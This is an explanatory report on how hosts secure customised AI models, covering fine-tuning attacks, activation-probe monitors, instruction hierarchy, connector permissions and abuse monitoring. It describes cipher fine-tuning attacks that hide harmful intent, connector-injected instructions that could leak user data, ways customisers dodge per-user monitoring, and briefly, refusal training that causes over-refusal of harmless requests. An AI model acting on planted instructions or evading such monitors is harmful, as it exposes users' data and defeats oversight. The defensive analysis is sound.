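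If further work confirms these results, hosts could run such a repair after every job, including those that passed the test. But a model that answers none of 330 harmful requests could still answer nearly 1% of such requests in general. Training on refusals might also make a model turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as some from locksmiths or pharmacists, so the host should test for that too. A repair also lasts only until someone trains the model again, and Akram and colleagues point out that a host often knows neither which examples did the damage nor whether the customiser will fine-tune again.

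### Monitoring the fine-tuned model in use

In 2024 OpenAI said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Repeated testing lets the host apply newly written tests to variants it approved months earlier, even if their weights haven't changed.

Most monitoring checks the text going into and out of a model, and works in much the same way for every hosted variant. Fine-tuned models also allow a more specialised method. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested *activation probes*, small classifiers that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Once the model has processed the whole request, the host takes the activations from one layer, and the probe converts them into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score exceeds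 a threshold, the host can block the answer or send the case to a reviewer.

The study focused on fine-tuning that hides its harmful purpose from people and text filters. It tested the probes on seven such attacks, six harmless fine-tuned models, and 57 more that the researchers had trained on separate exam subjects. The probes identified harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, including for kinds of attack that were not in their training data. At every false-alarm rate, they did better than both a separate, unmodified model that screened the requests and the fine-tuned model itself when asked whether a request was harmful. Relying on the fine-tuned model is also risky because the customiser may have trained it to give the wrong answer.

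Probes add very little computing time. They carry over from one fine-tuned model to another, so a host would not need to build a new one for every customer. But only whoever runs the model can read its activations, and on Microsoft's cloud that is Microsoft. The researchers also found that information about harmfulness was spread over at least 100 separate directions in the activations, and warned that a single probe could miss some of them.

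The study describes the probes' false-alarm rates as "low to moderate", which could still be a serious problem in a busy product. If a variant received 100,000 harmless requests a day and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of them, 1,000 answers a day would be blocked or delayed. A host could reduce the damage by using the probe to select conversations for a slower, more accurate check.

A host has good reason to combine several of these measures, because in Li and colleagues' experiments, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks made at another. For a small host with limited money, testing the finished model and comparing it with the base model is probably the best place to start, since this can reveal deliberate harm and accidental damage.

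### Why OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is giving up most of this work. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI says the remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base models they are built on. It will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027.

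OpenAI said it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer uses now required it. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to customers, which said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The quoted passages do not mention safety.

The timetable fits that explanation, because a company that considered the service dangerous would be unlikely to have kept it open for another eight months to the customers who used it most. The company may have welcomed not having to test every new model, but there is no evidence that this motivated the decision.

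The effect on safety depends on what customisers do instead of fine-tuning. Review is easier if they go back to using instructions. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, says a few firms with specialist teams are training models more than ever, while most others now work on the instructions and tools around a model. Sawers reports this view and that of Rinat Abdullin, a consultant who considers fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

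Other customisers will take their training elsewhere. In May, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon still offered it for Claude. In April, three weeks before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini to more than a dozen of its cloud regions. OpenAI's timetable covers only its own self-serve platform, so Microsoft's customers need to check Microsoft's dates. Customisers can also fine-tune a model with published weights on their own machines and decide for themselves whether to test the result.

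## Limiting permissions and checking later changes

A customiser who gives up fine-tuning usually relies on instructions and connected tools instead. The base model keeps its original safety training, and most of the risk comes from what the variant can do with a user's accounts and data. Five things limit this risk: the order in which the model ranks instructions, the access a user grants at sign-in, the labels on each tool, the user's confirmation of individual actions, and the settings a workplace administrator controls. Software enforces some of these limits, while others are only declarations by the customiser or behaviour the model learned in training.

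### Whose instructions come first

A variant's model can receive conflicting instructions from different parties. For example, the tenants' association might tell its renting assistant to discuss only housing, and a member might then ask it for a lasagne recipe. OpenAI sets out how its models should resolve such conflicts in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

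OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, customisers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Every policy in the Spec and every instruction has an authority level. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Neither customisers nor users can override rules at the top two levels, "root" and "system". The customiser's instructions come next, so a customiser's *system instructions* rank below OpenAI's "system" level despite their name. The user's instructions follow, and guidelines come last, as weak defaults that the context can displace.

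So the renting assistant should decline to give the lasagne recipe, because the association's instructions outrank a member's. If she asks it to make fun of her kitchen, it should generally do so, because a user's request can override the Spec's default against abuse. But it should refuse to help make a bomb, even if she or the association instructs it to.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) already wanted the model to obey customisers and users except in specific categories that required a refusal or a safer answer. But one change affects customised models that can take actions. The principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions has moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly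 waive it. Customisers outrank users, so they can presumably waive it too. For example, they might instruct a scheduling assistant to move clashing appointments without mentioning that it has done so. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although Anthropic's Claude Opus judged that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

No software enforces this order of precedence. OpenAI trains its models to respect it, but all the instructions reach the model as text, and the model can follow the wrong one. It can also mistake text from a web page or a tool for an instruction, and the new Spec lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. Writing "never delete an appointment" only makes deletion less likely, so it is much safer for a customiser to leave out the deletion tool.

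### Three tools for one calendar

Suppose the association builds a connector called Visit Planner, which manages repair visits in members' Outlook calendars. The first version only lists visits. The association later adds a tool that books them, and then one that deletes them.

When a member connects Visit Planner, she signs in to Microsoft, which holds her calendar. Microsoft shows her what access the association's server has requested. If she agrees, Microsoft issues an access token, a string of characters that the server attaches to its later requests. The token carries *scopes*, named permissions such as `Calendars.ReadWrite`. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how this system, based on the OAuth 2.0 standard, works in Microsoft 365. A scope names a type of data, an operation and sometimes how far the access extends. `User.Read` lets an app read the profile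 of the person who signed in, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profiles of everyone in the organisation.

Microsoft's software enforces these scopes. If the association's server tries to delete an appointment with a read-only token, the software blocks the deletion, regardless of the model's output. The protection is weaker when the customiser also runs the service that holds the data. For example, the association keeps Repair Diary's records on its own server, so it decides what each token allows. OpenAI requires plugins to request only the permissions they need and to tell users about all of them, but here OpenAI relies on the customiser to apply the limits.

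The customiser also labels each tool with three *annotations*, each either true or false. Visit Planner's tools would need these scopes and annotations:

| Tool | Scope | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_visits` | `Calendars.Read` | true | false | false |
| `add_visit` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | false | false | false |
| `delete_visit` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | false | true | false |

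The last two tools need the same scope, so a member cannot use Microsoft's permissions to let Visit Planner book visits but not delete them. Only the association's own code, the annotations and the assistant's safeguards distinguish booking from deleting.

`readOnlyHint` is true for a tool that retrieves or calculates something without changing anything. `destructiveHint` is true if a tool may do something destructive or irreversible, such as deleting, overwriting or cancelling. `openWorldHint` is true if a tool deals with the public internet or other open-ended destinations. It can be false for a tool confined to one private account.

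Small design changes can change which labels are correct. If `add_visit` also emailed the plumber an invitation, `destructiveHint` would have to be true because nobody could take the email back. If the member could enter any email address, `openWorldHint` would be true as well. The association also couldn't label `delete_visit` non-destructive just because Outlook lets people recover deleted appointments, since under OpenAI's rules a tool can count as destructive even if its effects are reversible.

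Annotations are only declarations, and OpenAI states that they "do not grant permission" and do not replace scope checks or human confirmation of irreversible operations. The assistant's own software safeguards use annotations, so a wrong annotation can weaken those safeguards.

As one such protection, the assistant can show the member a request to `delete_visit` and send it only if she approves. Software enforces this pause, but the assistant must first classify the action as needing approval. If it relies on the annotation and the association has labelled `delete_visit` read-only, it may send the request without asking.

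The member also approves a request without seeing what the server will do with it. She might agree to delete one visit, but a programming error might delete the whole series. If the connection fails after `add_visit` has booked the plumber, the model may try again and book a second visit. OpenAI asks customisers to make tools safe to retry where possible, or to state clearly when a retry may repeat the effect.

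### Workplace administrators

An administrator can make some of these decisions for a whole organisation. Microsoft 365 distinguishes between *delegated* permissions, which let an app reach only what the signed-in person can reach, and *application* permissions, which work without anyone signed in and can cover every mailbox or calendar in the organisation. Application permissions typically require an administrator's consent. According to Longo and colleagues, Microsoft tightened its default settings in mid-2025 so that employees need an administrator's approval to install new outside apps. Software enforces these decisions, just as it enforces the ChatGPT workspace settings that block outside variants or restrict internet domains.

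An administrator still needs to know what an app will be able to do. Longo and colleagues found more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps, but could assemble usable descriptions and lists of permissions for only 1,069. Part of the gap arose because their software could install only 432 apps and they excluded descriptions that were very short or not in English. But Microsoft's stores also differ in what they disclose. When the researchers installed a Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and Microsoft's general marketplace, only Teams showed any information about permissions.

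The researchers then looked for apps whose permissions did not fit their purpose. They sorted the 1,069 apps into 24 groups by description and used three statistical methods to find unusual sets of permissions within each group. All three methods flagged 139 apps (13%). These apps are not necessarily malicious, since some requested fewer permissions than similar apps and others may have had good reasons for an unusual design.

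To show an administrator which permission is out of line, Longo and colleagues calculate a "surprise score". For a permission that an app requests, the score is

log(1/*p*) / log *N*,

where *N* is the number of apps in the group and *p* is the share of them that request the permission. Suppose a group contains 50 calendar apps. If only one of them asks to read everyone's email, that permission scores 1. If half of them ask for it, it scores about 0.18. The study did not cover connectors for ChatGPT or Claude, but the calculation needs only descriptions and lists of permissions, so an administrator could apply it to connectors too.

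### What custom GPTs collected

Scopes limit what a server can take from an account, but the model also sends data to a tool in each request. Two large studies examined the data sent through actions, the links to outside services that customisers defined for custom GPTs.

For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) collected 119,274 custom GPTs in May 2024, mostly through independent catalogues. Only 4.6% of them (about 5,500) used actions. These GPTs contained 4,592 different actions, most of which customisers had taken from other companies.

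An action's specification describes each piece of data it accepts, such as "city" or "email address of the user". The researchers used GPT-4o to sort these descriptions into 145 types of data, with about 92% accuracy. Nearly half of the actions collected at least five items of data, and a fifth collected at least ten. This method can miss data that an action collects only while running.

OpenAI prohibited actions from collecting security credentials, but 9.1% of GPTs with actions had one that did. Most of the credentials were API keys, which software uses to identify an account, and 0.7% of the GPTs collected passwords. Either can be more dangerous than a scoped token, because a password usually gives access to the whole account, while a scoped token can be limited to a task such as reading a calendar.

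Other actions collected more than their purpose required. One GPT suggested healthy recipes and needed only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. But its customiser had added a second action, for advertising, which received the user's entire request, including health details. Some customisers seem not to have known what they had included, since a few GPTs still contained OpenAI's example actions, such as one for an imaginary pet shop.

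Wu and colleagues next compared the data each action collected with its privacy policy, and report that only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed their data collection. "Clearly" is slightly too strong, because some of the actions they list as fully consistent have policies that describe the data only in broad terms.

In another respect, the 5.8% may be too low. Two people checked the software's verdicts on 625 items of data. The paper's accuracy rates suggest that policies properly disclosed about 150 of these items, and that the software wrongly marked about 70 of the 150 as undisclosed or contradictory. One such mistake would exclude an action from the 5.8%. These counts are rough estimates, because the published rates are averages. The broader finding is more secure, since about three-quarters of the 625 items actually lacked a proper disclosure.

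Many of the privacy policies had little to do with the actions they were listed for. Among the policies that appeared at least four times, a third belonged to outside services such as GitHub, 27% were empty, and 5% were OpenAI's own privacy policy. A check that an action has a valid privacy policy address would accept all of these.

Carrillo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after studying 5,286 GPTs, which sent 44,102 parameters (individual items of data) to outside services. About 35% of these parameters, or roughly three per GPT, could carry sensitive or identifying information. Only 15% of the privacy policies fully disclosed what the GPT shared. Wu and colleagues' figure was 5.8%, but the two studies used different samples and definitions, so the difference does not show that disclosure improved.

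OpenAI's current rules for plugins address several of these problems. They require a privacy policy to state what personal data the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long the customiser keeps it. Plugins may not show advertisements, request the user's precise location or try to reconstruct whole conversations. Before listing a plugin, OpenAI could compare its tools' inputs with its privacy policy, much as Wu and colleagues did, and have a person check any apparent omissions. Rejecting plugins on such a comparison alone would be unfair, because the researchers' software often misjudged proper disclosures.

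### Snapshots and live servers

Reviewers see a plugin's permissions and data only as they are at the time of the review. OpenAI keeps a copy of the skills and listing text, and customisers can change these only by uploading a new package, which goes through its own checks. The tools run on the customiser's server, and OpenAI holds only a snapshot of their definitions.

After a plugin is published, OpenAI scans its server daily and compares the tools it finds with the approved definitions. A customiser can usually request an extra scan, for example after changing the server. OpenAI assesses each tool's changes separately, so a problem with one tool need not delay the others. Eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks, without a new package. New tools remain unavailable until approved, but approval can be automatic, so a person may never look at them.

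Suppose the association adds `add_visit` to its server after members have used the read-only version of Visit Planner for a month. ChatGPT does not offer the new tool until it has passed OpenAI's checks. Members' existing tokens allow only reading, so the tool cannot book anything for a member until she also grants the wider scope, which she can refuse to do.

Members are not asked for new permission when the association adds `delete_visit`. OpenAI checks the new tool, but anyone who uses `add_visit` has already granted `Calendars.ReadWrite`, which also covers deletion. If the association had requested that scope from the start, members would not have been asked for new permission when it added either tool. A rule against requesting unnecessary permissions therefore limits both what the first version can do and what a customiser can add later without asking users.

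When OpenAI objects to a change in an existing tool, it holds the update. ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition but still sends requests to the live server. If the association changes `list_visits` to require a flat number and OpenAI holds the update, ChatGPT will keep sending requests without one, and the new code may reject them. OpenAI therefore advises customisers to keep their servers compatible with the approved definitions until the new ones go live.

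The association can fix the tool and request another scan, or appeal to the review team. An appeal pauses all automatic updates to the plugin's tools, and the association would have to withdraw the appeal to make other changes. OpenAI says that if the finding is valid, fixing the problem is usually faster than appealing.

Anthropic leaves more of this work to users. It warns them that tools can change after review, and advises them to read the requested scopes carefully when they sign in and to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave. This advice is hard to follow, because a member might notice a missing appointment but is unlikely to remember how Visit Planner described its tools in June.

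### How often connectors change

PromptArmor tracked connectors that were already live on ChatGPT and Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed in some way:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed which inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began giving the model general instructions | 283 |
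| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to create, edit or delete content | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

Some of the changes were large. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number labelled destructive rose from zero to four. Slack's connector went from one permission scope to 34. An administrator who approved either connector in early May would have approved a considerably less powerful version than the one employees were using by July.

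PromptArmor, a security vendor, sells monitoring of these changes, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its headline figure of one connector change every nine minutes combines changes across all connectors. Over six weeks, that is about 6,700 changes, or fewer than three per connector on average, and 63% of connectors did not change at all. The 21 read-only connectors that gained the ability to write were less than 1% of all connectors. PromptArmor's count also does not separate changes that OpenAI or Anthropic had examined from those that nobody had examined.

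Wang, Jha and Lin independently counted 888 apps in early May, which is fairly close to PromptArmor's 1,014 ChatGPT connectors, but their count does not cover the rate of change. Other researchers could check that rate by saving the tool definitions at regular intervals and comparing them. Until someone does, PromptArmor's figures are best treated as a reasonable first estimate from an interested party.

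If they are roughly right, people could review far more of these changes. At ten minutes each, checking every new tool, rewritten description and changed input in the table would have taken about 580 hours. Two or three full-time reviewers could have done that for both directories over the six weeks. A company with less time could start with changes that add new scopes or let read-only connectors write, since there were only about a hundred of these.

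ChatGPT had added a field that lets a connector place text directly in the model's context, alongside the descriptions of its tools, and 283 connectors began using it to give the model general instructions. Most did so to help the model use their tools well, but the text can also influence the rest of the conversation. For example, a connector called Aleph instructed the model to send feedback through one of its tools whenever another tool gave poor results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with. OpenAI now forbids plugins from using such text to override its safeguards, seek secrets or direct unauthorised transfers of data. A reviewer cannot tell from Aleph's instruction alone whether it breaks that rule, because that depends on what the model puts in the feedback.

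### What a scan of definitions cannot see

Comparing definitions does not reveal changes that affect only the code, such as the secret copying of Repair Diary's letters to an advertiser. With Visit Planner, the association could start keeping a copy of every appointment that `list_visits` reads, hire a new company to store the data, or introduce an error that shows one member another member's visits.

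The scope withstands such changes better than any other limit on Visit Planner. Even badly faulty code cannot delete anything from a member's calendar with a read-only token, but with `Calendars.ReadWrite` it could remove appointments when the member had only asked to see them. No scope, however, controls what the association does with an appointment after its server has read it.

Retesting the tools can reveal some of these changes. OpenAI already requires customisers to keep the reviewers' test account available. OpenAI could use that account to call `list_visits` every week on a calendar with known contents, then check both the answer and the calendar. This would catch a tool that had begun deleting appointments, and probably one that returned the wrong appointments.

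Copying is harder to detect, because the tool would still give the right answer. A reviewer could put an email address that exists nowhere else into one of the test appointments and wait to see whether anyone wrote to it. That might expose a customiser who sold the data to advertisers. If the customiser only kept the data, the base-model developer would have to inspect the server to find out, or else take the customiser's word.

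## Monitoring hosted variants in use

A base-model developer cannot see inside a customiser's tool server, but the model's host can more easily monitor the model's side of each exchange with that server. How much the host learns depends on what it may store, who may read the stored text, and whether the host is the base-model developer or a cloud partner.

### What a request reveals

Suppose the tenants' association puts its renting assistant on its own website, using OpenAI's API, and a member asks for a letter about her broken boiler. To write it, the model calls a tool to get her repair record from the association. OpenAI's computers therefore handle the system instructions, the list of tools, her message, the tool call, the record and the finished letter.

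OpenAI also holds billing details and usage statistics for the association's account, which it calls "system data" and treats separately from what customers write. Google similarly records the length of requests and the speed of responses for the OpenAI models it hosts, even when it stores no prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. These figures alone can expose a problem. If an association with 2,000 members goes from 500 requests a day to 400,000, someone has probably stolen its access key or it has started reselling access.

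User reports are another source of evidence, which Microsoft relies on alongside automated detection and trained reviewers. A base-model developer gets such reports most easily from users of its own assistant, who know whose product they are using. A member who gets bad advice on the association's website may not know that OpenAI made the model, and will probably complain to the association.

### What the host cannot see

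The model's host would receive the same messages whether the association presented its assistant as a qualified lawyer or put a clear warning above the text box, because a request does not include the web page around the chat. This makes some of the most important usage rules hard to enforce. For example, Anthropic requires human review of high-risk advice, but that review happens after the answer has left the host's computers, so traffic from a customiser who obeys the rule can look exactly like traffic from one who ignores it. To check, Anthropic would have to try the product as a user, ask the customiser for evidence or wait for a complaint.

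The host usually doesn't know who the end user is either. Requests from the association's website come from the association's server, so thousands of members look like one customer. Anthropic requires customers with zero data retention to send requests from their own servers, and rejects any that come straight from a user's browser. Users of the base-model developer's own assistant, by contrast, each have an account with the developer.

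The host also cannot follow what happens to an answer, or to data sent to a tool server. If the host sees the model write a polite letter about an unpaid bill, it cannot tell whether the letter will go to one landlord or whether a fraudster will send it to 50,000 strangers.

### How long each route keeps conversations

How much the host can see also depends on how the customiser bought access. The main documents are OpenAI's guide to data controls on its API, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, AWS's *Data retention* and Google Cloud's rules on abuse monitoring. Microsoft has its own rules for the OpenAI models it hosts in Foundry, its service for building on AI models. Anthropic's privacy help pages give the retention periods for Claude's workplace chat product.

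| Route | How long the host normally keeps prompts and answers | Main exceptions | Who may see them, besides the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own assistant: Claude at work | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, and their classifier scores up to 7 years | Anthropic |
| Direct API: OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | OpenAI |
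| Direct API: Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| API with zero data retention: OpenAI | Not at all | Images that may show child sexual abuse, and flagged content from customers under investigation | OpenAI, in those exceptions |
| API with zero data retention: Anthropic | Not at all | Flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic, in that exception |
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention for eligible customers | AWS, but not Anthropic |
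| Amazon Bedrock: OpenAI models | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Zero data retention for eligible customers | AWS's automated systems, but not OpenAI |
| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and OpenAI's flagship models | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention for approved projects | Google, and automated tools from the model's maker |
| Microsoft Foundry: OpenAI models | A sample of flagged traffic, probably up to 30 days | No storage or human review for approved customers | Microsoft, but not OpenAI |
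| Microsoft Foundry: Claude | As on Anthropic's own API | As on Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |

Two of these periods are less certain than the rest. According to Anthropic's current API documentation, the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. But in late 2025, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promised only to delete API content within 30 days, and the company's settings page still labels 30-day retention "standard". Customers without a special agreement should assume that Anthropic may keep their conversations for 30 days. For OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, the figure comes from an employee's answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), because Microsoft's data page no longer gives a period.

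Who can read a conversation depends on the model as well as the cloud company. If the association uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI receives none of its prompts. If it uses Claude through Microsoft, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, as Microsoft explained when it launched the service. Anthropic's safety staff may also review flagged content from the version hosted on Microsoft's own computers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason.

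The separation is stricter on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, where AWS runs each developer's models in accounts the developer cannot enter. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, however, Bedrock customers who wanted it at first had to turn on a setting called `provider_data_share` (InfoQ, 2026). AWS now says it shares no content with model makers and describes that setting as a legacy option. Customers who want Fable today have to let AWS keep the traffic and, if necessary, have AWS staff read it. Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to notice when Bedrock customers misuse its most capable public model.

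Google and Anthropic describe monitoring on Google Cloud differently. Google tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says that the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Both statements would be true if Anthropic's software analysed the logs inside Google's cloud, but neither company says whether it does. A customer with strict confidentiality duties should get written confirmation of how this works. For OpenAI's flagship models, Google holds the logs, but OpenAI decides which customers may have zero data retention. Customers that OpenAI has already approved for its own API need separate approval for Google Cloud.

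For most of its own Gemini models, Google logs only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google are exempt from this logging by default. These customers are probably among Google's larger and better-known ones, but their variants may also have the most users.

### What zero data retention leaves visible

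Zero data retention has exceptions, partly because many tools for customising a model need storage. Anthropic's version does not cover skills and files stored on its servers, or requests in which Anthropic connects the model to an MCP server. OpenAI's does not cover uploaded files or fine-tuning jobs. So if the association uploads its renting guide to Anthropic as a skill, Anthropic keeps the skill under its standard policy, even if it stores none of the members' conversations. If the association instead sends the guide as system instructions with each request, Anthropic need not store it. A base-model developer can therefore sometimes inspect how a customiser has adapted the model without being able to read what the variant tells people.

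Anthropic also keeps the results of its automatic safety classifiers under these agreements. It may know, for example, that an account produced 40 fraud warnings last week, even though it doesn't have the conversations.

OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. It can end the arrangement for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, and then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing. Honest customers need that protection, but the notice also gives dishonest ones a chance to stop or move elsewhere.

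### From an automatic warning to a human reader

Monitoring usually starts with a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's classifiers read both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and assign each a type of harm and a level of severity. Amazon's also give a level of confidence. According to an April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may apply them to models that customers have fine-tuned. If the classifier is fast enough, the host can block an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic includes such real-time enforcement among its safeguards.

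A single warning is weak evidence, so the host next looks at the account as a whole. Suppose the renting assistant handles 1,000 harmless messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. That would produce an average of about ten false warnings a day, usually between four and sixteen. Sixty warnings in one day would be a good reason to look more closely.

The host also has to consider what the variant is for. Tenants often quote threats from their landlords, so the renting assistant may set off far more warnings about violence than a recipe assistant. Comparing its warning rate with its own past rate, or with the rates of other housing services, would be fairer than applying one limit to every variant.

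Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists espionage, data extortion and repeated attempts to get around safeguards as examples. Anthropic also looks for stolen access keys. Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time but differ from what the real customer normally sends. To find such patterns, the host has to store something about earlier requests.

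Customer-supplied identifiers let the host look for patterns in individual users' requests. The association's software gives each member a random code and attaches it to all of that member's requests. The host counts the warnings for each code and reports the codes that stand out to the association. Only the association knows which member each code belongs to, and it can then deal with that member without switching off the assistant for everyone else.

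Microsoft introduced a tool for OpenAI models that scores each of a customer's users for abuse. It identifies each user by a code in a field of the request and analyses their messages automatically. Microsoft tells customers not to put sensitive personal data in this field. The customer gets a dashboard that, according to Microsoft, shows how many users are potentially abusive and lists them. Microsoft's ordinary abuse monitoring is separate and examines the customer's Azure resource as a whole, so it cannot distinguish one user from another. Anthropic offers *user profiles*, in which a customiser can give it information about the customiser's own customers. Anthropic keeps these profiles until the customiser deletes them, even under zero data retention.

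A dishonest customiser can give all users the same identifying code, or attach a new code to every message so that no user seems to misbehave twice. The host can at least notice this. For example, if 10,000 messages arrive with 10,000 different codes, the codes probably do not identify people.

Human review is normally the last step. At Microsoft, a language model may first re-examine a sample of the flagged conversations, and an employee may then read those that the model could not classify with enough confidence. Employees look up individual requests by number, from secured computers, and need a manager's approval each time. Reviewers for services in the European Economic Area also work there. Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter.

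In April 2026, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to customers' text, but the October version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows staff to review flagged traffic from Claude Fable. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails questions to the address on the customer's account, so a customiser whose account uses a former employee's address may miss the only warning.

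### Why most warnings are false

As with fine-tuning jobs, most warnings are false when violations are rare. Suppose a base-model developer hosts 100,000 variants, of which 300 violate its rules. That rate of 0.3% is close to the 0.27% that Shen and colleagues found in the GPT Store. A detector that catches 95% of the violating variants and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 285 violating variants and 1,994 compliant ones, so only about one in eight flagged variants breaks the rules.

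In general, the share of flagged variants that really violate the rules is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of all variants that violate, *s* is the share of violating variants that the detector catches and *f* is the share of innocent variants that it wrongly flags. With *b* as low as 0.3%, improving *s* hardly helps. A perfect *s* of 100% would add only 15 real cases to the 285. To make half of the flagged variants real violations, the developer would have to cut *f* from 2% to about 0.29%.

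A second check can achieve much the same thing more easily. Suppose a slower and more careful model re-examines the 2,279 flagged variants, confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent ones:

| Stage | Violating variants | Innocent variants | Share that really violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants | 300 | 99,700 | 0.3% |
| Flagged by the detector | 285 | 1,994 | 12.5% |
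| Still flagged after the second check | about 257 | about 100 | 72% |

If a person needs 15 minutes for each case, the second check reduces the work from about 570 hours to 89. It also helps protect privacy, because staff would read the conversations of about 100 innocent customisers instead of nearly 2,000. But the developer misses 43 violating variants instead of 15. It could look for some of those by reviewing a random sample of the variants that the second check cleared.

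This improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both models react to the same words, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. If it wrongly confirmed 40% of the innocent variants instead of 5%, nearly 800 of them would remain, and only about a quarter of the cases that reached a person would be real. A second check therefore works best if it uses different evidence. For example, the first might read messages while the second looks at the customiser's website, the age of the account and any reports from users.

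Violations may also be more common among variants that users report. If 3% of reported variants break the rules, about 60% of the detector's warnings about them will be correct. That would be a good reason to examine reported variants first, even if most complaints are unfounded.

Repeated monitoring produces more false alarms. If the developer runs the detector every month and its mistakes are independent each time, it will flag more than a fifth of innocent variants at least once in a year (1 − 0.98¹²). If the mistakes are not independent, fewer customisers will be wrongly flagged, but the same ones will be flagged repeatedly. Keeping a record of which variants reviewers have cleared, and why, would spare both reviewers and customisers some repeat investigations.

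### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Classifiers look for kinds of misuse that the base-model developer already knows about. To discover new kinds, the developer needs a general picture of what people do with its models, preferably without having staff read thousands of private conversations.

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, and the company's help pages for *Commercial Customers* explain how it protects users' data. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and a short description. The system discards groups that come from too few people, because a description of a very small group could identify someone. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes. For example, they might see 4,000 conversations about writing to landlords,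 and an unexpected group in which landlords ask for fake court notices.

Clio protects individuals by showing analysts only groups above a minimum size, so they may never see misuse of a harmful variant that has a dozen users. A visible group is evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but it doesn't prove that any particular customiser is responsible. The developer still needs classifiers and account-level checks to find the source.

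Google uses a different method for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Its systems turn customers' text into anonymised *shingles* (short overlapping fragments) and analyse patterns of use. Finding the same fragments in requests from many accounts could reveal a coordinated campaign. In its April rules, Amazon reserved the right to share anonymised classifier statistics with the companies whose models it hosts. A base-model developer could use these to see whether a type of misuse was becoming more common on Bedrock, but not to identify the customers involved.

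### Confidentiality and the new monitoring schemes

In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for what it calls Covered Models, the Fable and Mythos families. The rule made these models difficult for organisations with zero data retention to use, and customers objected strongly. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported the day after the requirement began that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement.

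The objections were mostly practical. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold safety reports, all under rules about who may read them. Promising to limit access to a few Anthropic employees does not satisfy a rule that forbids access by any outsider. Customers also told Anthropic that they would have to notify their own clients and change contracts if it too stored their data.

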